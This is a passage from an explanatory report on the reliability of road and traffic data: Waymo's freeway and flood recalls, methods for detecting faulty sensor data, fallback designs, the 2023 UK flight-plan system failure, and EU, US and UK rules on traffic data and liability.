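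California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, nearly a year after the company's freeway service began. The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the incursions had recurred after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May events, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo also stopped freeway driving in its other markets to "evaluate our performance", according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

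On 19 November Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles over the closed lanes, and it was still working on the remedy. This recall covers its fifth- and sixth-generation systems, while the June recall covered only the fifth, so the problem is unlikely to come from one generation's hardware alone.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn's closed-lane events and described the recalls as standard steps in refining its technology. It also states that its cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure doesn't resolve the DMV's concern, because crash statistics leave out cars that drive through construction zones without crashing. The published accounts don't include the number of freeway trips, so the rate of these incidents can't be calculated.

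All 13 events in the June recall happened on just three days, which shows a difference between a fleet and ordinary traffic. Human drivers vary, so some notice a confusing closure and turn away. Waymo's cars share software and maps, so if one car misses a closure, the next probably will too. However, the company could also use the shared map to send one car's discovery to all the others within minutes. On 18 May, either this didn't happen in time or the seven cars entered at different places.

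A second recall filed on 19 November concerned a collision at an intersection. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car was following a police officer's directions when something temporarily hid the officer, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The software apparently let the car go once it could no longer detect the officer, although an instruction to stop still applies when the view is blocked. Waymo had completed an update for this fault on 6 November.

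### Flood water that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected water that might be impassable on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. It slowed but kept going, and the water swept it into a creek, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo defined the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop when a car detects such water on higher-speed roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles.

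A flood warning or closure notice might have kept the car off this road, but its sensors had already supplied enough information to justify stopping. The software made the wrong decision, and more data would not have fixed that fault, although it could have kept the fault from being noticed.

The car had not confirmed that the water was too deep, because sensors detect the water's surface more easily than the road beneath it. A detailed map could help by recording the road's height. If the car measures the water's surface 40 centimetres above that height, the water is 40 centimetres deep. The US National Weather Service warns that about 30 centimetres of rushing water can carry away most cars. Measuring the surface is difficult because still water reflects little laser light back to the car, and Waymo's report doesn't indicate whether its cars attempt it.

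Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, because another vehicle may hit the car from behind. That may explain why the defect was confined to higher-speed roads, though Waymo gave no reason. Slowing down makes sense for a puddle and, as in a construction zone, shortens the distance needed to stop. But it doesn't make deep water passable, so a car that slows and continues is still in danger.

### Keeping the cars away

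As an interim remedy for the flood defect, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive. On the day of the San Antonio incident, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off higher-speed roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. Such restrictions can take effect within hours, while new driving software needs development and testing. Waymo was still developing the final remedy as of its May report, and in a letter about the recall, NHTSA (2026) told the company to describe that remedy in an amended report.

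The interim limits failed within a month. On 20 May, another empty Waymo car drove into a flooded intersection in Atlanta and stayed there for about an hour until the water receded, CarScoops reported. Waymo said this was partly because the water rose faster than the National Weather Service issued alerts, according to EVwire. If an underpass floods 20 minutes into a storm and the alert arrives at 35 minutes, the cars have only their sensors to rely on for 15 minutes.

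A passenger's account suggests that the driving behaviour had not changed much either. Rachel Knudsen told a local television station that her Waymo got past one pool of water in Atlanta but slowed less than she expected before hitting a second, which was not especially deep, according to The Washington Times (2026). This is one person's impression of a shallow pool, so it is weak evidence about the defect. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already paused it in San Antonio. By 25 May it had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

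Restricting a car's operation therefore shifts its dependence from its sensors to whatever information triggers the restriction, and that information can also be late or missing.

| Measure in 2026 | Information it relied on | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 April: cars stay off faster roads at times and places with a high flood risk | Weather alerts and changes to the map | A car was stranded in Atlanta on 20 May |
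| After the April events: limits on freeway driving until Waymo improved its handling of closures | Probably notices of planned closures | Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May |
| 6 November: software update to reduce exposure to closed lanes | Not stated | Three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November |
| From 11 November: no freeways in California, and soon none elsewhere | The map's record of which roads are freeways | Waymo was still working on a remedy in late November |

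The freeway ban relies on the least information. The car only has to identify which roads are freeways, not which lanes are closed, and a road's type rarely changes overnight. But the ban also keeps cars off open freeways. Trips take longer and move to city streets, which have more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, and a different balance of risks.

The DMV will lift its ban when Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, would have to contain the same kind of evidence. A few weeks without an incident would not be enough. The 13 spring events took place over 38 days but fell on only three of them. If such days arrive at random at that rate, the chance of two weeks without an incident is about one in three, even if the fix changed nothing. If the 13 events had been independent, that chance would have been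 less than 1 percent.

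## How can a system notice bad data, and what can it fall back on?

Simple rules can catch most missing and stale data. False readings that look ordinary are harder to catch and usually require independent evidence, such as data from a neighbouring sensor or from phones moving along the road. A system's response to bad data can also do harm. In August 2023, the software that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control detected an impossible route and shut itself down, and its backup did the same when it processed that flight plan.

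### Time stamps and expiry

The simplest check compares the age of a reading with a limit. It detects stale data, and it also detects missing data if readings are due every 30 seconds and the software raises an alarm when one doesn't arrive. It can't detect a false reading that arrives on time.

The time stamp has to show when the sensor or phone took the measurement. If a data company instead stamps a speed when it publishes it, a speed that is already five minutes old looks new. If the software fills an outage by repeating the last value and stamps each copy with the current time, the old value never expires.

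The right limit depends on how quickly the data loses its value. Google's 2021 figures for live speeds and 17-week averages allow a rough estimate. In New York, predictions from live speeds had an error 6 seconds smaller than predictions from the averages for trips starting immediately, but 18 seconds larger for trips an hour later. If the gap changes steadily over the hour, the two are equally accurate after 15 minutes, and a planner should then switch to the average. The same calculation gives about 12 minutes for Los Angeles and 28 for Singapore, while in Tokyo the errors were equal from the start.

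Closures and accident reports can stay true for hours or months, so each needs its own end date or a regular request for confirmation. Expiry can fail, as it did for Google Maps' incident reports in October 2026. A service could detect such a failure by counting its old reports, because a sudden rise in day-old crash reports suggests a software fault.

### Range and stuck-value rules

Range rules flag values outside set limits. In *Data Performance Threshold*, Kim (2024) examined about 643,000 readings of vehicle count, occupancy and speed that roadside detectors in Oregon and Washington collected during one week in November. About 1 percent counted as outliers, but Kim warned that an outlier is not necessarily an error. A crash can slow a motorway from 60 miles per hour to 3 within minutes, and a filter that discards extreme readings would remove that one when it is most useful for route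 planning.

PeMS, California's archive of detector data, tests each detector on a whole day of samples instead of judging single readings. *Measuring Traffic* (Bickel, Chen and colleagues, 2007) explains that one 30-second sample is hard to judge unless it is truly abnormal, while a day's samples usually make a bad detector easy to recognize. The test uses vehicle count and occupancy because most of California's loops report only those two measurements.

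For each day, PeMS counts a detector's samples with zero occupancy, those with occupancy above zero but no vehicles, and those with implausibly high occupancy. It also calculates the entropy of the occupancy readings, −Σ p(x) log p(x), where p(x) is the share of samples with the value x. A detector stuck at one value has an entropy of zero, because p is 1 and log 1 is 0. Changing traffic produces varied readings and a higher entropy. If a detector fails on any of these four measures, PeMS marks it as bad for the whole day.

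*The Freeway Performance Measurement System (PeMS), PeMS 9.0* (Varaiya, 2009) lists a later set of tests, with the limits for detectors on the main carriageway and the kind of fault each test may reveal.

| What PeMS counts in a day's samples | Urban limit | Rural limit | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy of zero | 59% | 75% | Dead detector, or missing data recorded as zero |
| Vehicles counted, but occupancy of zero | 50% | 50% | False occupancy |
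| Occupancy above zero, but no vehicles counted | 2% | 2% | False count |
| Occupancy above 0.7 | 20% | 20% | Coil stuck on |
| Same occupancy repeated | 50 times | 50 times | Frozen, and so stale, reading |

Whether a detector is marked as bad depends partly on where the developers set these limits. The 2007 description put the limit for high occupancy at 0.35, half the later figure. The developers had tuned the original limits to large urban districts. When PeMS added rural districts, the 59 percent rule marked detectors as bad although their data looked good, because quiet roads are empty most of the time. Raising the limit to 75 percent for rural roads reduced the false alarms, but a rural detector that reads zero for 70 percent of the day now passes even if its coil is failing.

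The timing is a greater problem for route planning. PeMS can assess a detector's data only at the end of the day, so it treats a detector as bad today if it was bad yesterday. A detector that fails at 7 a.m. keeps its good rating through the rush hour, and one repaired overnight stays marked as bad for another day. A daily check therefore misses sudden failures like those that doubled the forecast errors in Hamad and colleagues' experiment.

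Checking several values together can reveal errors that don't show up in any one of them. Suppose six cars cross a coil in 30 seconds at 60 miles per hour (26.8 metres a second) and cover it for 5 percent of that time, or 1.5 seconds. The average car then appears to be 26.8 × 1.5 / 6 = 6.7 metres long, which is about right for a car plus the coil. If the detector counts each car twice, the apparent length falls to 3.4 metres, too short for almost any car, although a count of 12 is ordinary on its own. This check needs a separately measured speed, which most Californian loops lack because PeMS calculates their speeds from an assumed vehicle length.

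Caltrans, California's transport department, noted in 2025 that PeMS spends much of its computing power on identifying bad detectors. Even so, Caltrans' *Next Generation C1 Loop Detector Reader* (2025) reports that about 30 percent of the data from the state's roadside stations was unusable, and that this had improved little over a decade.

### Agreement with neighbouring sensors

Traffic in adjacent lanes tends to rise and fall together, so a sensor that stops following its neighbours is suspect. At a station on Interstate 210, Bickel and colleagues plotted the occupancy readings from four lanes against one another. The loop sensors in lanes one and two had intermittent faults that were hard to detect from each sensor's own readings but obvious from the plots.

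Comparing neighbouring detectors catches false and frozen readings, and it can show whether a zero means an empty lane or a broken detector. If a detector registers no cars while the next lane carries 12 in the same half-minute, it is probably broken. Each comparison has to use the usual relationship between the two detectors, because the inner lane often carries more cars at a lower occupancy than the outer ones, and ramps change the pattern.

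Traffic counts allow a stricter test, because every car that passes one detector should also pass the next if there is no ramp between them. If one detector counts 1,000 cars an hour and the next counts 1,500, at least one count is wrong, and a third detector usually shows which. The test is unreliable over short periods because a growing queue can hold cars between the detectors. Maheshwari describes an earlier method that avoided this by adding up flows over a period such as 24 hours, which is too slow for a planner choosing a route now.

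Maheshwari's method uses a neural network to estimate the constant proportion by which each sensor overcounts or undercounts. Trained on simulated traffic, it recovered nearly the true counts in simulated tests, but those tests don't show how well it would work with real detectors. Caltrans' *Improving Transportation Information Resilience* (2020) describes a project that also aims to find systematic errors, using the relationships between detectors in a network.

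Comparing a detector with its neighbours fails when they share a fault. If a roadside cabinet loses power and the software records zeros for all four lanes, the readings match even though they are wrong. A useful comparison therefore includes detectors on a different cabinet and phone line. Correct readings can also be labelled with the wrong lane. *Potential Erroneous Degradation of High Occupancy Vehicle (HOV) Facilities* examines carpool-lane detectors with this problem, which can make a carpool lane look more congested than it is.

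### Comparing a report with moving vehicles

Speed data from cars and phones can be used to check a road detector because they don't depend on its hardware. *Exploring the Use of Probe Vehicle Telematics Data for Freeway Detector Speed* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared speeds from connected cars with those from six Californian detector stations over two weeks in March 2023. The study used only periods for which PeMS had complete readings, so PeMS's own tests had presumably found nothing wrong.

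At three stations, the detectors' speeds mostly agreed with the cars' speeds within 5 miles per hour in lanes without trucks, except late at night. At the other three, the detectors often read 5 to 10 miles per hour too low. One of these, at Temecula, was accurate in congestion but read too low in free-flowing traffic. Its speeds had a 0.99 correlation with the cars' speeds, so a fixed adjustment might correct it.

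The reporting cars made up only 1.9 to 3.4 percent of traffic at the six stations. The differences varied more after midnight because few cars were reporting, and grew in lanes with more trucks because the sample contained no trucks. The method therefore works best for checking car lanes in the daytime.

Phone counts can also help test whether a road is closed. If phones arrive independently, at an average of λ per interval, the chance of seeing none on an open road is e^(−λ). This is 0.25 percent for a road that averages 6 phones per interval and 61 percent for one that averages 0.5.

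How strongly an absence of phones indicates a closed road also depends on how common closures are. The next table assumes that one road in 1,000 is closed at a given moment, that no phones appear on a closed road, and that an interval lasts five minutes.

| Phones normally seen per interval | Chance of none if the road is open | Chance the road is closed after one silent interval | Silence needed for more than 99% |
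|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.25% | 29% | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 5% | 2% | 20 minutes |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.16% | 2 hours |

On a busy motorway, a few minutes of silence from app users is strong evidence of a closure. On a quiet lane, one silent interval raises the chance of a closure only from 0.1 to 0.16 percent, and two hours of silence may just mean that it is night. The system therefore has to compare the current count with the normal count for that hour and weekday. A failed data feed can also cause silence, but it would probably affect many roads at once. Once the app has marked a road as closed and diverted its users, their absence is no longer good evidence that it is still closed.

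Phones moving at normal speed along a road listed as closed are strong evidence that the road is open. Suppose an app lists a motorway as closed, and 90 percent of such reports are right. If the motorway is closed, the app might still wrongly place an average of 0.1 phones from other roads on it per interval, and the chance of seeing three or more would be about 0.015 percent. If the motorway is open but most of the app's users have left it, an average of 2 phones might remain, and the chance of seeing three or more would be 32 percent. Three or more phones at normal speed are therefore about 2,000 times as likely if the motorway is open, and seeing them lowers the chance that the closure is real from 90 percent to about 0.4 percent.

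The calculation assumes that the software can tell the two carriageways apart. A closure often affects only one direction, and phones on the other side may be only 20 metres away, so the check has to use each phone's heading as well as its position. Police cars and roadworks crews can also move along a closed road, though seldom at motorway speed in a steady stream.

On busy motorways, a service could use this check to question a false closure within minutes. The false closure of the A3 near Wiesbaden lasted more than half a day. Google has not said publicly whether it ran such a check or, if it did, why the closure stayed in place.

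A false closure on a quiet lane can turn away the few drivers whose phones would show that it is open, so the service needs other evidence, such as a call to the road authority. But phone data can still reveal that a quiet lane marked as open has long been closed. If a lane normally shows one phone a day, the chance of a month with none while the road is open is e^(−30), or practically zero. Some argue that Google should have noticed that nobody had crossed the Hickory bridge since 2013. Years without phones would have been strong evidence of a closure, but only if Google had a normal count from before the flood or from similar streets nearby. This method would not detect a collapse by the next morning.

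### Learned detectors of unfamiliar data

Written rules catch only the faults that somebody has anticipated. A learned detector scores each input by how much it differs from the training data, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a cut-off. One common design uses a network trained to compress and reconstruct normal readings. The network reconstructs unfamiliar patterns badly, so the difference between the input and its reconstruction serves as the score.

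The best-known measurements of how well systems detect unfamiliar data come from image recognition, not traffic. In one test in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2018), a standard method missed 34.7 percent of unfamiliar images and the paper's improved method missed 4.3 percent, with both set to raise false alarms on 5 percent of familiar images. The unfamiliar images came from a different collection, so slightly wrong sensor readings would probably be harder to detect.

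Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sensors are faulty, and a detector catches 95 percent of faults with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. It raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about one alarm in six is real. Now suppose the planner acts only when a second check also raises an alarm. If that check has the same rates and its errors are independent of the first's, about 90 correct alarms and 25 false ones remain.

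Learned detectors can also mistake unfamiliar data for normal data. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) tested networks that learn how probable an image is. Some networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than new photographs of animals and vehicles. A smooth or frozen sensor signal might likewise score as more normal than real traffic, so the simple stuck-value rule is still worth keeping.

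### Prediction intervals

Even when no check has found a fault, a system can give a range instead of a single time. In place of a 30-minute forecast, it might give 24 to 36 minutes, a range that should contain the true time on 90 percent of trips. Conformal prediction builds such a range from any model's past errors. Suppose a service has 99 recent trips that the model did not train on. It sorts the model's errors on those trips by size and takes the 90th smallest, say 6 minutes. The range for the next trip is the forecast plus or minus 6 minutes.

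This works for any distribution of errors. If the next trip is the same kind as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so within 6 minutes. Statisticians call this similarity between trips exchangeability, which means that their order doesn't matter.

A sensor that fails in a new way breaks this condition, because the 99 trips contain no errors of that kind. If errors follow a bell curve and their size doubles, as it roughly did for a typical model in Hamad and colleagues' experiment, a range meant to contain 90 percent of trips contains only 59 percent, but is still presented as a 90 percent range.

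The guarantee also holds on average across trips, not for each trip. If newly failed sensors affect 5 percent of trips, the range contains the true time on at least 85.5 percent of all trips (90 percent of the unaffected 95 percent). That may look acceptable on a monitoring screen even if the range is wrong on every affected trip.

A service can keep separate lists of past errors for different conditions, such as trips with and without silent sensors, and give wider ranges to the trips with gaps. This works only for faults that a check has detected and that have happened often enough to fill a list. For new faults, *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) adjusts the range as results arrive. With a target of 10 percent misses and a typical small step size, each miss lowers the miss rate used to set the range by 0.9 percentage points, and each success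 raises it by 0.1. These changes balance only when one trip in ten misses, so the long-run rate returns to the target. But the method updates only after trips finish, so drivers in the first half-hour of an outage still get ranges that are too narrow.

A wider range is most useful for promising an arrival time, because raising the upper estimates made route choices slightly worse in Long and colleagues' test.

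### Choosing a fallback

A fallback is the simpler or more cautious behaviour a system switches to when its data seems unreliable. If a live feed is lost, the natural fallback is the historical average for that hour and weekday, which did about as well as ten-minute-old data in the Seoul simulation.

A planner's forecast can move gradually towards the average travel time as its live data ages. Bickel and colleagues found a straight-line relationship between the travel time implied by current speeds and the travel time some minutes later on every Californian freeway they examined. Suppose a trip usually takes 50 minutes and current speeds imply 70. The line might add 80 percent of the extra 20 minutes to the forecast for a trip starting now and 20 percent for one starting in an hour, giving 66 and 54 minutes. If the latest data is half an hour old, the planner can use the line for half an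 hour ahead.

PeMS uses a similar blend when too few vehicles pass to give a reliable speed. At about 1 a.m. on one stretch of Interstate 80, speeds calculated from a single loop jumped to 120 miles per hour and then fell to 30, while traffic was moving at a nearly constant 64. PeMS combines each new estimate with the previous one, weighting the new one by N/(N + 50), where N is the number of vehicles in five minutes. The weight is one-sixth for 10 vehicles and two-thirds for 100.

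When a single sensor fails, the software can estimate its reading from neighbouring sensors. PeMS uses past data to fit a line relating the readings of each pair of loops at the same location, predicts the missing value from each working neighbour, and averages the predictions. Bickel and colleagues suggest taking the median instead, because a neighbour may have an undetected fault. If the predicted counts from three neighbours are 14, 15 and 30, the mean is almost 20 and the median is 15.

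Catalán Pastor, Congeduti and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Traffic Sensors Malfunctions with Deep Learning*, tested neural networks as substitutes for failed loop sensors on a road in The Hague. Using vehicle counts from November 2019 in 15-minute intervals, the networks predicted the counts at six loops on the main road, either from ten loops at its entrances and exits or from all 16. The reported errors are totals in vehicles, so they are useful only for comparing the set-ups.

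| Type of network | Ten surrounding loops | All 16 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 131.8 | 198.5 |
| Convolutional (TCN) | 115.6 | 117.9 |

Leaving out the main-road loops did not make the forecasts worse, and the recurrent network improved, probably because the larger input required more training. A network that never uses the suspect loop is also unaffected by its false zeros. But the test covered one road for one month with all ten surrounding loops working, and a shared outage would disable some of them too. Substituted values also need to be labeled, since filling gaps can make forecasts worse.

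A second data provider can cover for the loss of the first. Caltrans found that combining its own data with purchased data gave better performance estimates than its own data alone. On one day in September 2008, about 70 percent of Caltrans's detectors were sending good data, compared with 88 percent of Traffic.com's, according to Varaiya. Purchased data also needs testing, and Caltrans (2026) describes a project to compare it with the department's own detectors, weighing stations and cameras. If two providers buy position data from the same company and that company fails, as Wejo did in 2023, both may lose data on the same day.

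When no better data exists, the planner can warn the driver. A specific warning, such as "bridge ahead reported missing, not confirmed", gives the driver a reason to slow down or turn back. Drivers probably soon stop reading a general notice that routes may be inaccurate, because it applies to every trip. The warning also has to appear before the last turn that avoids the hazard.

The strongest fallback is to refuse to use a road, or to offer no route at all. A driver who is refused a route may switch to another app with the same data, so refusing a whole trip makes more sense for a driverless car, which its operator can keep parked, as Waymo did during the floods.

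### How the UK's flight-plan system and its backup both stopped

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped automatic flight-plan processing for UK airspace. The system used rules written by programmers, not machine learning. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) reports that one of the rules required by the specification was missing.

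The flight was from Los Angeles to Paris, and its plan met international standards. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, converted the plan to another format and added extra waypoints (named points along a route). The UK software then looked for where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. It found the entry point but could not use the first two candidates for the exit, because Eurocontrol had added them and they were not in the original plan. The next candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain a DVL, but it referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

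The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it. It correctly treated this as impossible, raised a critical error and disconnected itself so that false data could not reach the controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same. Both systems were offline about 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. This protects against a broken machine, which was the backup's main purpose, but not against an input that the software can't handle.

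The remaining fallback was for staff to enter data by hand, which cut processing from a typical 800 plans an hour to about 60. Controllers also had four hours of stored flight data, but it became less accurate as flights changed speed or route. The operator limited traffic to 360 flights an hour at 11:00, 60 at 12:20 and 30 at 13:00. The review found no safety incidents caused directly by the failure. It estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total.

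The repair took hours partly because the system kept receiving the same plan. A message left the queue only after the software had processed it, so the plan stayed at the front and stopped the software again whenever engineers reconnected the software. More than four hours passed before they contacted the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, which estimated that it found the solution within 30 minutes. Its engineers had the message moved to a separate queue, and normal processing resumed.

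The review panel concluded that the design should have included a better way to contain such data, for example by quarantining it. The manufacturer and the operator explained why they had designed the software to stop instead. Later messages can amend earlier ones, so losing one could corrupt the next. The software also couldn't determine whether the problem affected one plan or many. Stopping kept errors from reaching controllers and triggered an alarm that brought in an engineer.

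Those reasons justify caution after the first failure more than they justify giving the backup the same plan. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented that. The backup could have set aside the message being processed when the main system stopped, alerted a person, and continued with the rest. If the next few plans had also failed, the problem would clearly have been wider, and stopping would have been safer.

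Two independently written programs would have been less likely to contain the same mistake, but the operator cited the cost of developing, integrating and checking a second one. It uses independently written programs only for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar. The operator also estimated that matching 80 percent of the automatic capacity by hand would take about 200 more people and £10.75 million a year, and would introduce more errors. The panel accepted that this was not justified. The operator's immediate fix was to add filters to the system that passes plans to the processor, so that the same combination of circumstances can't stop the processor again.

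## Who must supply correct road data, and who answers for errors?

Road authorities have more precise legal duties to supply correct data than navigation companies do. A US federal rule gives states 10 or 20 minutes to publish most closures on major highways, but it doesn't bind private apps. EU law binds both authorities and apps but sets no deadline in minutes or hours. The British government has the power to make authorities publish their traffic orders digitally, but had not used it by late September 2026. None of these rules compensates people who get hurt. A new EU liability law, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets injured people claim compensation without having to prove that the company was careless.

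### The EU rule on traffic information

The main EU text, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/670* (2022), has applied since January 2025. It binds road authorities and operators, makers of digital maps, and anyone who gives drivers real-time traffic information, including services such as Google Maps. It covers all public roads open to motor traffic but excludes most private ones, so it would not cover a street like the one in Hickory.

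Each member state must run a national access point, a single online gateway to its road data. Authorities must supply the data they hold on closed roads and lanes, roadworks and temporary traffic measures. They must also supply lasting restrictions such as one-way streets, speed limits, height limits and the conditions for using tunnels and bridges. These duties already apply on every road the regulation covers. For accidents, dangerous road surfaces, traffic speeds and a few other kinds of data, they apply only to motorways and other main roads until the end of 2027. Bridge closures are in this second group, although road closures are in the first. A closed bridge on a country lane is presumably also a closed road, but the text is unclear on this.

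The largest gap is in the words "what they hold", because authorities only have to share data they already collect in a machine-readable form. A council can therefore keep recording closures on paper, and a map may lack a closure even though nobody has broken the rule.

Apps must include the traffic regulations and restrictions that authorities publish through the access point, along with temporary traffic management measures, at no extra cost to the user. An app therefore may not ignore a published lorry ban because its users would prefer a shorter route. Ordinary road closures come under a looser duty, which requires apps that show them to process updates in time for reliable use.

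Each update on a closure must give its location, type and the period it covers. These details could prevent some of the errors on Google Maps. A planner that used the end date would reopen the road automatically. Lane closures and road closures are different types of event, so a correct update would not show a narrowed motorway as closed.

The rules on correcting errors set no specific deadlines. A company that finds an error in somebody else's data must help to report it to the source "without delay". Whoever holds the data must correct errors, including those reported by drivers, "in a timely manner". This applies to maps, restrictions and closures. For speeds, queues and travel times, the regulation requires only that the information be changed or withdrawn as soon as possible after the situation changes.

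These rules were already in force when Wiesbaden complained that Google had taken hours, not minutes, to remove the false closure of the A3. The regulation sets no numerical time limit against which a court could judge that complaint. It is also unclear who would have been in breach. Google probably counts as a holder of the closure data in its own system, but the error may have come from a supplier, which remains responsible for the quality of its data.

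Each member state enforces the regulation. Its officials may ask a company or authority for a description of its data and a declaration of compliance, and they must check a random selection of the declarations. The regulation sets no fines. It leaves member states to agree on minimum data quality with the industry, so it has no equivalent of the American percentages.

### The US rule: percentages and minutes

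In the United States, part 511 of the federal highway regulations (eCFR, *Real-Time System Management Information Program*, 2010) requires every state to run a traffic information program for its interstate highways. In metropolitan areas of more than a million people, the program must also cover other highways that the state has designated as important. States had until November 2014 to cover the interstates and until November 2016 to add the others.

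| Information | Time limit in large metropolitan areas | Time limit elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Construction that closes a road or lane | 10 minutes from the closure | 20 minutes from the closure |
| Crash or other incident blocking a road or lane | 10 minutes after verification | 20 minutes after verification |
| Dangerous weather conditions, or a closure they cause | 20 minutes after observation | 20 minutes after observation |
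| Travel times on motorway-type roads | 10 minutes after calculation | None |

In large metropolitan areas, agencies must also report a reopening after construction within 10 minutes, so the rule there covers outdated closure reports as well as missing ones. Most of the other time limits start only when the agency knows about the problem, so staff who take an hour to verify a crash and publish it five minutes later have met the rule.

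Programs must be designed to be at least 85 percent accurate and 90 percent available. Availability is the share of expected values that are present, and accuracy is how closely the values match a source assumed to be correct. If accuracy is measured only on the values that arrive, a program can meet both minimums while supplying a correct value about 77 percent of the time (0.90 × 0.85). A program can also meet the availability minimum with a tenth of its data missing, enough to roughly double a typical model's error in Hamad and colleagues' experiment.

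The percentages are less strict than they look, because they are targets for the design of the program. Each state chooses how to measure quality, with the agreement of the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), so 85 percent in one state may not mean the same in another. States may also meet the rule with purchased data, so California's broken loop detectors do not breach it as long as the program as a whole is good enough.

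Private apps appear in the rule only as possible suppliers to a state or users of its data. If a state buys speed data from a company, the state has to meet the rule's minimums, and the company owes the state only what their contract requires. An app that copies a state's closure list has no duty under the rule to copy it correctly or to remove a closure when the road reopens.

The FHWA monitors states' compliance as part of its oversight of federal highway grants and can withhold money from states that do not comply. The rule includes no fines and no procedure for drivers' complaints.

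### Britain's digital traffic orders

British councils use traffic regulation orders to restrict roads, for instance by making a street one-way or closing it for repairs. Most of these legal documents are on paper. The Department for Transport's *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025) describes a central database of digital versions that anyone can use for free. Its intended uses include better satnav routing and information about closures.

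Section 93 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the Transport Secretary in England, and ministers in Wales, to make regulations requiring authorities to provide details of their orders. The regulations must state who receives the data, when and in what format, and they can cover orders made before the regulations existed. Ministers may use the power only if the data would help driverless cars or electronic equipment that helps people drive other vehicles, which should include satnavs. The section does not cover Scotland, so it would not have helped the villages beside the A9.

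Councils' duty to publish traffic regulation orders digitally had not started by 29 September 2026, according to AppyWay's *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* (2026). AppyWay, which sells software for creating these orders, expected the regulations to go before Parliament soon, after which councils would have about 12 weeks to start publishing new orders digitally. The government is giving each highway authority in England £37,000 towards the cost, about £5.9 million in all. The penalties for failing to comply were still undecided. AppyWay overstates the law when it describes digital data as already a legal requirement, because the relevant section only gives ministers the power to require it.

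The delay has frustrated the industry. In an open letter reported in TransportXtra's *Open letter calls for certainty on D-TROs*, AppyWay's chief executive and organizations including the RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, argued that driverless cars can't follow traffic rules that they can't read. AppyWay has a commercial interest in an early deadline, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

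Even a complete database would not fully describe road closures. The digital version is an extract of the order and has no legal force, so a copying mistake changes what drivers see without changing the law. An order also gives permission to close a road but doesn't show whether the road is actually closed. A temporary order may run for several weeks although the crew needs the road for only three nights, and an app that treats the whole period as a closure will show the road as closed when it is open. Police can also close a road after a crash without waiting for an order.

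### Is wrong road data a defective product?

People hurt by bad navigation data have usually had to prove negligence, as Paxson's widow is trying to do in North Carolina. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), like the 1985 law it replaces, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It treats software as a product whether it runs on a phone or on a company's servers, and it covers products that a business supplies free of charge, so a free navigation app can qualify.

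According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules. But an update that changes a product's original functions or its risks can legally make it a new product, so an app released in 2015 may come under the directive after a major change. A routine map refresh probably wouldn't be enough.

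The harder issue is whether false data makes the software defective. The directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide courts in reading the rules, state that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of the old law in 2021, after an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader was injured, but the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

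A navigation company could compare a missing bridge to the horseradish case and argue that its software worked properly but was given wrong information. The injured person has a strong answer in the directive's recitals, which extend liability to digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. Their first example is "the continuous supply of traffic data in a navigation system". Such a service counts as part of the product if the manufacturer controls it.

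This makes the legal status of live data fairly clear. The status of the stored road map is less certain because no recital mentions it. A court could treat the map either as the content of a digital file or as a component the planner needs in order to work. The second reading seems more natural for a map that the company continually updates and uses to calculate routes. No court has yet decided the point under the new directive.

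If a carmaker authorizes another company to supply traffic data for its built-in navigation, that data is within the carmaker's control even though the carmaker didn't produce it. Merely letting drivers connect any phone to the dashboard screen doesn't bring the phone's services within the carmaker's control, because allowing a connection doesn't amount to consent to those services.

### What a claimant must prove

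The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Damage means death, injury (including medically certified psychological harm), destroyed data or damage to property, except property used only for work. Lost time and other purely financial losses don't count by themselves, so neither a commuter who spent an extra hour on the Wiesbaden diversion nor a haulage company whose deliveries arrived late could claim anything under the directive.

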